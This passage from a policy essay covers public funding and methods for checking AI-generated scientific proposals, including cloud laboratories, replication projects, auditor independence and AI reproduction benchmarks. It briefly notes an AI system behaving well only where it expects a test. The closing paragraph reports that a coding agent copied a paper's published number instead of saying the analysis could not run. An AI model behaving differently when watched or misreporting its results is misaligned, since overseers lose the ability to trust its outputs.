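Over time, a fixed budget could even buy less of some kinds of physical testing. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. At that rate, a fixed budget pays for half as many drugs after nine years. They also expect the cost of physical validation to stay high without major investment in scientific infrastructure.

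Mo's range describes a world in which the volume of claims grows as fast as task length and nobody expands checking, so a government could not use it as a forecast when deciding how many laboratories to build.

### When tests pass false proposals

A larger laboratory also makes more mistakes in total. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies the effects of those mistakes over time. In its model, an AI system generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system trains on the accepted ones.

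They prove that such a system will eventually find every true result in a finite field, without accepting anything false, under four conditions. The system must never lose a true result it has found, and it must keep generating each undiscovered one often enough. The verifier must accept each true result with at least some minimum probability and never accept a false one. The system can recover from rejecting a true result because it will generate that result again, but a false result stays in once accepted.

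Most laboratory tests do pass some false results. For those cases, Avestimehr and colleagues derive the expected number of false acceptances for each new true one. When true discoveries are rare, it is approximately

(false-pass rate × share of candidates that are false) ÷ (detection rate × share that are new and true).

In the invented example, this ratio is 1.06, or 4.75 false passes to 4.5 true ones. But the ratio rises as a field matures, because the easy discoveries are made first. If the share of proposals that are true fell from 5% to 1%, there would be 5.5 false passes for every true one. To keep false results below 10% of everything that passes, the laboratory could let through only about 0.5% of false proposals when the true share is 5%, and 0.1% when it is 1%. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap".

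This is a reason not to spend new money only on more tests of the same quality. Suppose people in the invented example use every proposal that passes. A false proposal then has a 5% chance of going into use, with the laboratory's approval, if it is tested, compared with 2% if it is not. On average, each extra test therefore puts more false proposals into use than it keeps out.

People use about 22 false proposals a month at the start, counting both routes. Doubling the tests raises that to about 25, and halving the proposals lowers it to about 12. Retesting whatever passes takes those nine extra tests and lowers the number from about 22 to about 17.

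These totals would change if people used untested proposals more often. If they used 10% of them, the same test would halve the risk from each false proposal. If people act on everything that passes, a test reduces risk only when it passes a smaller share of false proposals than people would have used without it.

False results can also multiply. In *NOVA*, a false result that the verifier accepts can make the system more likely to generate similar ones after retraining. Something similar could happen in practice if AI companies trained on a public laboratory's published results, including its mistakes. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits correlated errors and verification time. Correlated errors would make the problem worse because retesting, the obvious remedy, would be less likely to catch the false results.

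They also show why cheaper generation does little for discovery once testing is the main expense. If each proposal costs $1 to generate and $99 to test, and all of them are tested, free generation would let the same budget cover only 1% more proposals. Halving the price of a test would let it cover almost twice as many. When the budget can cover tests for only some proposals, Avestimehr and colleagues find no general rule for dividing it between generating and testing. The best division depends on how well someone can predict which proposals are likely to be true.

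### Choosing what to test

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat triage as a filter in front of human experts. An AI system rejects some candidates and the experts review the rest. The average number of reviews for each true solution that gets through is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *M*)],

where *p* is the share of candidates that are true, *R* is the share of false ones that the filter rejects, and *M* is the share of true ones that it rejects by mistake. With 5% true and no filter, experts need 20 reviews for each true solution. To get the 15% true share in the invented example, the laboratory would need a filter that rejects about 72% of false proposals while losing 5% of true ones.

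That is within reach for some mathematics. Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, a system that works in two steps. The first step goes through a solution piece by piece and lists possible errors. The second checks whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They tested it on problems with known answers, which they hid from the system, and used weaker models to imitate the situation where problems are too hard for AI to solve reliably.

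With one of these models and the filter set to reject no more than 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 70% of wrong answers to competition problems and 58% of wrong answers to research-level ones. Training the second step raised these figures to 90% and 62%. Asking the same model many times and counting the votes rejected only 38% and 36%. Extra votes eventually stopped helping, presumably because they measure the model's usual verdict more precisely but don't correct it.

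If the 58% rate carried over to the invented laboratory, the true share among tested proposals would rise from 5% to about 11%. A hundred tests would then confirm between nine and ten true proposals, slightly more than if the laboratory doubled its tests without the filter. The comparison is generous to the filter because the rate comes from mathematics, and proposals about materials or molecules may be harder to judge on paper. Nie and colleagues also set the filter using problems whose answers they knew, and a laboratory in a new field might not have enough settled cases to do that.

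Achim shows in a model of peer review that filtering could also get harder as generation gets easier. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor can see only how ambitious it is. Ambitious work used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate. When AI makes imitation easy, the editor has to demand increasingly ambitious papers to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones, and those papers take longer to review. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor follows the best possible policy. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge.

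Checking capacity varies in Achim's model because reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to do more good. A flood of weak papers can therefore drive reviewers away. Evidence that this has happened is mixed. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so total acceptances probably did not fall. In the model, better checking tools and better information before review begins would both help.

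The mix of proposals can matter more than the strictness of the checks. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports a preregistered test of automated research in two domains, in which stricter checks did not lead to better discoveries. The proposals from a single session with a language model tended to be either all workable or all unworkable, so a feasibility check could rarely tell them apart. A later analysis suggested that adding random proposals would have helped in one domain, but that analysis was not preregistered and the result needs its own test. A laboratory with a long queue might be able to use the similarity within batches by testing two or three proposals from each to see which batches deserve more tests.

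Most suggestions for triage combine cheap checks on many proposals with expensive checks on a few. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with computer simulations, then small experiments, and running full-scale experiments only when the evidence justifies the cost. *The Verification Bottleneck* suggests using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide what to check. Mo suggests running automated checks on everything, having people review a random sample and anything suspicious, and reserving full review for high-stakes claims.

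The invented example quantifies the difference between running a laboratory for productivity and running it for safety. Choosing the most promising proposals triples the confirmed findings, but 900 proposals remain untested and people still use 18 of them. Slightly more of those 18 will be wrong, because the laboratory has already picked out many of the true ones.

Suppose that people would use 20 of the 1,000 proposals without waiting for a test, and that the laboratory can pick 100 proposals that include half of those 20. Testing these 100 leaves 10 unchecked uses. Doubling the number of randomly chosen tests would leave 16, and halving the number of proposals would leave 8. If the proposals people are eager to use are no more likely to be true than the rest, the laboratory will confirm only 4.5 true proposals instead of 13.5. It would need no new instruments, but companies would have to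 tell it what they were about to use.

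## Budgets, bills and programme documents: what has been proposed and funded

Public money for testing AI-generated proposals has grown quickly since 2025, especially in the United States. Most of it pays for automated laboratories, and most of its advocates want it to speed up discovery. Some plans would fund independent checks specifically, but they are much smaller or have no budget yet.

### The National Science Foundation's cloud laboratories

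In July 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, invited organizations to form a network of cloud labs, which it calls "programmable cloud laboratories". The call for proposals, NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), offered up to $100 million for at most six laboratories. Each could receive up to $5 million a year for four years, so the budget could fund only five laboratories at the maximum of $20 million each.

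Only organizations that already had shared instruments could apply, and NSF would not pay for buildings. The money therefore goes mostly to automating existing laboratories and opening them to outsiders.

A year later, NSF announced $380 million over four years for 20 teams, an average of about $19 million per team, or $95 million a year for the whole network. The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding about $20 million. Penn State leads one team, with 21 industrial and institutional partners, and Boston University leads another. The laboratories cover biology, chemistry, metals, soft materials, electronics and several other fields. Academic and industrial researchers can use them, and each laboratory must recruit and train new users. Under the call, NSF releases the money one year at a time, depending on its own funding and each team's progress.

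Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate in charge, describes the aim as a cycle in which automated systems generate hypotheses, run the experiments and produce data that suggest the next hypotheses, with researchers alongside them throughout. This could be a very good way to find a catalyst, but if the team that wants the catalyst also chooses the experiments and interprets the data, nobody independent has checked the result.

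One requirement in the call would help with safety. Laboratories had to propose pilot projects on whether their automated methods are reliable and reproducible, and on why experiments fail. These pilots test the laboratory more than the proposals people bring to it, but a laboratory that has measured how often it passes bad samples can tell users how far to trust a pass.

NSF gives seven examples of users, including start-ups, students and people running many versions of one experiment. None of the examples involves testing someone else's claim. Someone who wanted to do that could presumably apply as an ordinary researcher, but would then compete for time with people who promise discoveries. Reserving a tenth of the network for independent checks would use about $9.5 million a year of the current budget.

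Astera's contribution could do more to get negative results published than its size suggests. It will pay for common data standards and ways to publish data and results quickly, and Astera wants scientists to release a fuller range of their output. Automated instruments record failed runs as well as successful ones, so publishing all the data would include the failures. Whether all the data is published will depend on the terms each laboratory gives its users, particularly companies.

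### Two bills in Congress

Two U.S. Senate bills would establish cloud laboratories in law. The *National Programmable Cloud Laboratories Network Act of 2025* (2025), written by Senators John Fetterman and Ted Budd, follows NSF's original plan for six laboratories. The *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act of 2025* (2025), or Cloud LAB Act, focuses on biology.

| | Fetterman-Budd bill (S. 3468) | Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676, H.R. 7801) |
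|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Fetterman and Budd | Senators Todd Young and Andy Kim; Representatives Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte |
| Laboratories | Up to 6 | At least 2 within two years and 3 more within four |
| Money | $30 million over five years, added in committee | No sum in the bill |
| Fields | Materials, biotechnology, chemistry and others | Biotechnology |
| Access | Remote users, who pay fees | Free or nearly free for nonproprietary work; a possible subscription for companies |
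| End date | September 30, 2031 | 12 years after enactment |
| Latest step | Reported to the full Senate, July 13, 2026 | Introduced in the Senate in August 2025 and the House in March 2026 |

The Fetterman-Budd bill has made more progress. It passed the Senate commerce committee in February 2026, and U.S. Senate records show that Senator Ted Cruz reported it to the full chamber, with amendments, in July. As of mid-2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology (Cloud LAB) Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on either the House or Senate version of the other bill since its introduction.

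The Fetterman-Budd bill's total funding is unclear. The senators' statement, reprinted in NC Political News' *Budd, Fetterman Bipartisan Bill to Create Network of AI-Enabled Automated Labs*, describes both $30 million over five years and up to $5 million per fiscal year for the six laboratories. If each laboratory received $5 million a year for five years, the total would be $150 million. If the total is $30 million, each would average $1 million a year, about a fifth of what NSF's teams are getting. In either case, NSF is already paying for 20 laboratories, compared with the bill's six. The bill's main effect now might be to give part of the network a legal basis and common standards.

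As introduced, the Fetterman-Budd bill lists nine purposes, including American leadership, lower research costs, commercial use of research and a domestic industry for laboratory robots. The purposes mention reproducibility only as a way to cut costs. Laboratories would have to report on the reproducibility of their results, their scientific output and user satisfaction. The bill does not reserve time for independent checks, fund replication or require anyone to publish negative results.

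Its financial rules could make independent checks harder to get. Each laboratory would need a plan to depend less on federal money, through user fees, licensing or membership charges. A laboratory funded by fees will run the tests that customers want to buy. A company will pay to find out whether its own molecule works, but hardly anyone has a reason to pay for a careful test of someone else's. Customers who dislike their results can also switch to another laboratory, a long-standing problem for certification laboratories.

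The Cloud LAB Act has a better pricing rule, under which people who do nonproprietary work would pay little or nothing. Researchers with small grants could then afford to do replications. NSF would also have to plan how to make the laboratories' data public in a secure form.

The Cloud LAB Act lists producing biological data for training AI models as its laboratories' first purpose, and giving researchers access to instruments as the second. *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)*, a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, presents the data as a way to compete with China. Better data may reduce the share of biological models' proposals that are wrong, but it will probably also help the models generate many more. If a laboratory spends most of its time producing training data, the share of proposals that anyone has tested could fall.

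### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy has far more testing equipment than either bill would provide. Its 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 people, receive roughly $20 billion a year and house particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers, according to the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026). Just 0.5% of that funding would slightly exceed NSF's annual spending on all 20 cloud laboratories.

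President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect these instruments with AI systems and scientific data. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within ten years. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including leading AI companies, chip makers and cloud providers. The Mission has since invested in 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and the automatic control of large experiments. It must also identify at least 20 national challenges in areas such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology.

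The White House wants to open federal laboratories to more companies. It recommends that officials weigh "innovative potential" alongside scientific merit when deciding who may use them. This criterion would favour a company with a new AI-designed alloy over someone who wants to remeasure an alloy that manufacturers already use, because remeasurement may be very valuable without being innovative.

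The July 2026 White House report is nevertheless the clearest official argument for checking. It describes the Genesis Mission as a generator of science that needs "a verifier equal in rigor and scale". It attributes the shortage of replication to a market failure in which scientists earn grants and prestige for new findings but very little for confirming someone else's. Its proposals include prizes for replicating or disproving influential papers, and standards that would let machines check a paper's data and code. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has also started an agency-wide replication initiative.

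The generator is much further along than the verifier. It has laboratories, corporate partners and an executive order behind it. The White House attaches no budget to the verifier and describes much of it as AI systems that rerun computer analyses, which would not reveal a contaminated sample.

The report also describes how AI agents might post bounties for replications and hire automated laboratories, which would return cryptographically signed results. The bounties would give replicators a financial reward, which they mostly lack now. A signature can prove which laboratory sent a result and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that the experiment was sound.

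### The Replication Engine

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank usually called IFP, has published a detailed proposal for automated reproduction. The Replication Engine would check papers whose results come from computation, such as statistical analyses and simulations. It would work like this:

1. An author submits a paper with its code and data, and the journal's submission system sends everything to the engine.
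2. One AI agent reads the paper and extracts the results to check, such as an estimated effect of schooling on wages.
3. The system rebuilds the software environment the authors used. A second agent runs their code there, isolated from other systems, and compares the output with the paper.
4. A third agent looks for programming errors and irregularities in the data.
5. A fourth makes reasonable changes to the analysis, such as leaving out a few extreme observations, to see whether the main results survive.
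6. The agents mark each part of the analysis green if it matches the paper, amber if there are small differences, and red if there is a serious error or something essential is missing.
7. The editors and authors receive the marks and decide what to do. If the journal publishes the paper, readers see them too.

Two public maps would record how unverified claims spread through citations and which groups of collaborators produce unusually fragile work. People could use them to choose which papers humans should replicate in full. The maps would be more useful for safety if they also covered citations in patents, medical guidelines and product documents.

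IFP asks for $10 million over three years, made up of $3 million a year from NSF for development and a total of $1 million in cloud computing credits from the government. The engine would process 2,500 papers in the first year and 15,000 by the end of the third, at an average of about $670 each. Most of that would pay for building the system. The computing credits come to only about $67 a paper, so later papers could cost much less, although somebody would still have to investigate disputed red marks.

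The pilot's 15,000 papers would be about one in every 600 published during its three years, based on IFP's figure of three million papers a year worldwide. Checking all three million would cost about $2 billion a year at $670 per paper, or $200 million at $67. IFP expects publishers, universities, foreign partners and private companies to take over the costs after the pilot, without much more government money. That may be optimistic, because IFP also argues that public funding is needed because no publisher will pay for a system that mostly benefits others.

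Most of these steps reproduce existing results, and the fifth goes a little further by testing whether a result depends on one particular choice. None involves collecting new data, so a green mark would mean that a paper's numbers follow from its code and data, but many readers would probably take it to mean that the finding is true.

The timetable is also too fast. Federal agencies would start accepting the marks as evidence in grant reports in the second year and require them in the third, the same year the pilot is supposed to show that the system works. If the agents wrongly gave a red mark to 2% of sound papers, an illustrative rate, up to 300 of the 15,000 papers could be affected, and some of their authors could have trouble renewing a grant. It would be safer for the agencies to wait until people had rechecked a random sample of the marks, including green ones.

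Readers would see only some of the negative results. They would see a red mark if the journal published the paper anyway, but an author whose paper was rejected might take it to a journal outside the system. IFP could fix this by publishing every mark, or at least the share of submissions that fail at each journal.

The White House report describes nearly the same arrangement as the proposal, with agents that read papers, rebuild the software and rerun the analysis, but in July 2026 it still called this a vision that researchers had outlined.

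### A fixed share for replication

The Federation of American Scientists' *Promoting reproducible research to maximize the benefits of government investments in science* comes closer to paying for the independent checking this subject requires. It proposes that NIH and NSF spend a consistent share of their funds on third-party replication of important findings, using prizes, contracts and cooperative agreements. The agencies would choose topics partly by asking the public where more evidence would most benefit society or science. NSF would also run a pilot with an outside body such as the Institute for Replication, which could choose studies deliberately, at random or both.

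Random selection would make it harder for an AI system to behave well only where it expects a test. It would also let people estimate how many findings in a field are wrong, which they cannot do from a list of suspicious papers.

The Federation does not specify the share. The White House puts annual federal research spending at roughly $200 billion, so a share of 0.1%, for example, would be $200 million a year, about twice what NSF is spending on cloud laboratories. The proposal covers research in general, so it would apply to an AI-designed molecule only after someone had published a finding about it, and it would never apply to much of the AI-written code in commercial use.

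The Federation also cites clinical trial registration as a useful precedent on negative results. The United States began requiring it for publicly funded trials in 2000 and privately funded ones in 2007, and in some cases fewer trials reported positive results afterward. A cloud laboratory could similarly require users to record, before the instruments start, what they are testing and what would count as a failure. That would cost very little and make it harder to run a test five times and report only the one success.

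### Formal verification in Britain

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the development of formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* put the programme's backing at £59 million before a change of plan in May 2026. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

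In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA programme director Nora Ammann argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people cannot verify it nearly that fast. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train AI models and has redirected it to tools that help agents and people write specifications and proofs. The first uses are in cybersecurity, and ARIA accepted funding applications for them until July 1. Power grids, medical devices and scientific models may follow.

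The approach relies on certificates, mathematical objects that can be hard to find but are much easier to check. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its target frequency every second. The square of the deviation then falls to a quarter of its previous value each second. Anyone who confirms that this always happens knows the grid will settle, however the controller was designed. For a real grid, an AI system might need a long search to find a quantity that always shrinks, but a small, trusted program could check that it does.

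There is some evidence that the method can work outside mathematics. Ammann notes that in an earlier US military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The proofs took a great deal of labour, which grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

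People would still have to get the specification right, since a proof about an insulin pump won't help if someone entered the wrong maximum dose. Ammann expects people to shift their attention to such assumptions, and part of the programme is meant to make them easier to inspect.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that block anything without a suitable mathematical guarantee. This would have made checking a condition of use. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so the programme aims to make verification cheap enough that organizations choose it. Cheaper proofs should still reduce unchecked use, but mostly among organizations that were already willing to wait for a check.

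ARIA wants the tools to be open source or permissively licensed by default, so they should be widely available. Anyone could then use them to check a rival's software, provided the rival released the code, the specification and the proof. The applications may stay proprietary.

### Why markets might not build the instruments

One economic argument for public laboratories is that some equipment costs too much for any single user to buy. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by someone who works in philanthropy, cites electron microscopes that cost tens of millions of dollars and X-ray sources that cost billions. Serving one more user costs comparatively little, and a single university or company would leave such instruments idle much of the time. If a $50 million microscope were worth $5 million to each of 20 companies, none would buy it alone, even though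 it would be worth $100 million to them together.

The essay calls the microscope a club good, meaning that many people can share it but the owner can turn people away. Because the owner can charge for access, the case for public money is weaker than for something like clean air. The 20 companies could form a consortium to buy the microscope, or an entrepreneur could buy it and sell time on it. Private companies already run automated laboratories. The case for public money is strongest where users are too scattered to organize, too poor to pay, or unable to predict how much they will need.

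Another advantage cited in the essay is that funding an instrument does not commit taxpayers to a particular hypothesis. If one idea fails, the microscope can test the next. That is sensible for a science budget, but safety work still needs someone to choose what to test.

Scientific instruments are scarce because no single user can justify the fixed cost, and a government can correct that by building them. But replication is scarce because scientists gain little from doing it. If a government only builds a new beamline, scientists will use it mostly for new work, since that brings them grants. Reserving instrument time for replication and paying for it directly would address this, and neither requires a new building.

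China is building more than 90 very large research facilities, according to Republic of Science, and its spending on scientific capital more than tripled between 2015 and 2024. American politicians often cite such competition as a reason to build more laboratories. The number of facilities is a poor measure of checking capacity because it leaves out the hours spent testing other people's claims.

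### Who stands to gain

Google DeepMind made four recommendations to governments in July 2026: access to the best AI agents for scientists, national datasets that agents can use, more facilities for testing AI-generated ideas, and peer reviewers who can use agents themselves. The first two would increase the number of AI-generated ideas. Scientists with good agents will mostly use them to produce ideas, though Google DeepMind argues that wide access would also let scientists evaluate the agents independently.

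Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent bench space and instrument time to people who want to test computational predictions, and that automated laboratories could follow the US Department of Energy's user-facility model. It notes that Britain, which already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory, has issued a call for ideas on automated laboratories. It also recommends partnerships with AI companies and cites its own work as an example. The company has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with its Co-Scientist agent.

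Those scientists may be completely honest, but Google DeepMind supplies both the hypothesis generator and the money. The arrangement would be more independent if the company gave the money to a body such as the Crick, let that body choose the hypotheses and agreed in advance that the body would publish the failures.

Public testing would benefit AI companies because successful tests make products easier to sell and failed ones produce data for improving the next model, all on instruments somebody else has paid for. Universities with automated laboratories would also benefit, because the Fetterman-Budd bill gives preference to applicants with existing infrastructure. Carnegie Mellon, which began a programmable laboratory project in 2024, supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator John Fetterman's *Fetterman, Budd Introduce Legislation to Create First National Network*. Duke University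 and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill have also endorsed it.

Most people who understand cloud laboratories well enough to advise Congress probably have some connection to one. Such connections don't justify rejecting the programmes, but they are a reason to look at the terms on which companies get their tests. The Cloud LAB Act's distinction between open and proprietary work is a good start, because a company would have to either pay or share information.

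Proprietary work is the harder case for safety. Companies own many of the AI-generated designs that could go into use soon, and if a public laboratory keeps their test results confidential, other users of similar designs might never hear about a dangerous flaw it finds. Public laboratories could offer a discount to companies that agree to have their results published after a delay, and could require immediate disclosure when a test shows a serious hazard in something already on sale. A company with a weak product might then avoid the public laboratory unless a regulator, insurer or large customer insisted on the test.

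## Experiments on checking: replication projects, auditors and AI reviewers

Researchers have been trying to check published science in bulk since 2011. The projects that needed laboratories finished fewer checks than planned, and a shortage of laboratories was not the main reason. This record is relevant to plans to fund testing, which are based on the assumption that money and instruments will produce reliable checks.

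### What organized replication has delivered

The best-known replication project repeated 100 psychology studies between 2011 and 2015. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. The New York Times (2026) gives the success rate as 39%, which is the share of replications that the teams running them judged to match the original result.

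The largest effort so far is SCORE, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded to find out whether people or machines can predict which findings will hold up. It ran from 2019 to 2026 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data. About 49% of the papers held up, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

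Small samples cannot explain most of these failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 measures that Tyner and colleagues tried. This variation is another reason to record what would count as a failure before a test begins.

SCORE also shows how hard it is to check a random sample. The researchers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but started replications of only 198 and finished 164, because each replication needed a feasible study and a willing team. Checkers lose much of the benefit of random selection when they test only the papers that are convenient to replicate.

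Replication was harder still in laboratory biology. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, and finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, reported that positive effects from the original papers were typically 85% smaller when repeated, and that fewer than half of the results were replicated.

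In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which released its results in 2025, 56 laboratories repeated 56 experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers, often with several laboratories repeating the same one. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria one uses. An independent committee accepted only 97 of the 143 replications as valid, so the number of laboratories taking part may be a poor measure of checking capacity.

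Reproduction is quicker, since nobody has to collect new data. The Institute for Replication, a research network, checked 110 recent papers from leading journals (Brodeur, *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*). Teams reproduced more than 85% of the claims. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. Teams still spent an average of 13 days on each paper, and *PaperRepro* (2026) puts the number of researchers at 347.

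More experienced teams found the papers less robust. Brodeur suggests they were better at spotting weak points, which seems likely, although experienced researchers could have chosen weaker papers. If he is right, adding inexperienced checkers would raise both the number of papers tested and the number that pass.

### Costs that more laboratories would not remove

Missing information caused much of the trouble in the cancer project. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports that none of the 193 experiments was published with enough detail for another team to design a repeat. The replication teams had to ask the original authors for protocols, data and materials, and for about a third of the experiments the authors did not reply or gave no real help. Once the work began, about two thirds of the protocols needed changes because cells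 or animals did not behave as the teams expected from the papers.

*Science* magazine reported that each experiment cost about $53,000, roughly twice the budget, and that a typical replication took nearly four years. Reserving a tenth of the National Science Foundation's cloud-laboratory network would provide $9.5 million a year, enough for about 180 experiments a year at that price. A second laboratory would not have made the experiments cheaper, because it would have had to wait for the same protocols.

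Missing data hindered reproduction in the same way. SCORE researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24%. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of the papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful authors may be more likely to share, so sharing probably does not account for the whole difference.

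Journals have since made a lot of progress on this without building anything. In the journals the Institute for Replication studied, the share of papers with a package of data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% by 2021. At the journals that appointed a data editor in this period, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment.

AI-generated work could be easier to check in this respect, because an agent's instructions, code and intermediate results already exist as files. A funder could refuse to test any proposal submitted without them. This rule would cost almost nothing and might save more checking time than buying another instrument.

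### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories.

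The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so they had nothing to gain from pleasing the factory. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

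Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new one, so better instruments or training cannot explain the improvement. Extra audits cannot explain it either, since factories in both groups had to have them. But the trial changed all the rules together, so its results cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists describe an experiment in which Gujarat's regulator sharply increased its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Those factories complied only slightly more often. The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of factories that the regulator's inspectors chose themselves. The economists estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of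 random ones.

The experiments support changing who hires the checker before paying for more checks. Random repeat measurements kept the auditors honest, but random inspections were a poor way to find the worst factories. A public laboratory could therefore let people with good information choose most of what it tests and reserve a smaller share for random tests to catch dishonest or careless checkers.

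The regulator in Gujarat could fine or close a factory after a bad reading, but most AI-generated proposals are not overseen by a regulator with such powers. An honest report on an AI-designed component will have much less effect if the company is free to ignore it.

### What happens when checkers have less time

Overload could make each check worse as well as lengthen the queue. Researchers can measure this effect among patent examiners because the US patent office sets how many hours they get for each application, about 19 on average. The allowance falls with each promotion, and an examiner near the top of the scale gets roughly half as long as a new one.

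*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that gave them less time per application. With less time, the same examiner searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the objections that take long to write, and granted more patents. The additional patents were weaker than average.

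A promotion changes how much time examiners get, and it also reduces their supervision. But senior examiners have more experience, which ought to make them better at finding reasons to refuse. Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record rules out the explanation that the office promotes lenient people.

An office in this position can appear to be keeping up, because its examiners meet their quotas and so keep the backlog flat, even as they approve more bad applications. A government that judges a testing laboratory by how many proposals it clears could get the same result, especially if AI doubles the submissions and the staff doesn't grow.

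The strongest evidence for more capacity comes from patent examination, provided that the capacity is used to give each check more time. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would cost about $660 million a year and save roughly $900 million, mostly through fewer lawsuits and less back-and-forth over applications. The saving depends on bad patents being expensive, so spending more time checking AI-generated hypotheses that nobody uses would not recover its cost in this way.

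### AI agents that rerun analyses

If AI systems could do the checking, a shortage of human hours would matter less. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested this in a 2024 randomized trial, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a social-science paper, its data and its code. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the paper or the code themselves.

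| | Humans only | Humans using ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams that used ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The assisted teams may have found fewer major errors because people look less carefully when they have an AI system to ask. If so, the gap could persist with newer models, but the trial does not show whether that was the cause.

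By early 2026, coding agents could do much of this work alone. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agent gets a paper's data and code, without the title or the authors' names, and has to work out the result. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and it got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right and every task right for 35.8% of the papers, partly because it often could not get old code to run. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest part of CORE-Bench, a similar benchmark.

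Recognizing a paper can inflate such scores. On the social-science part of CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both solved 100% of tasks when they could see titles and authors. Without that information, Claude Code solved 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench have a right answer that a person had already reproduced. Only ten test whether an agent notices that missing data or code prevents it from reproducing a result. Claude Code recognized all ten when it had only the files, but its score fell to 63.3% when it could also read the paper, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the analysis could not run.

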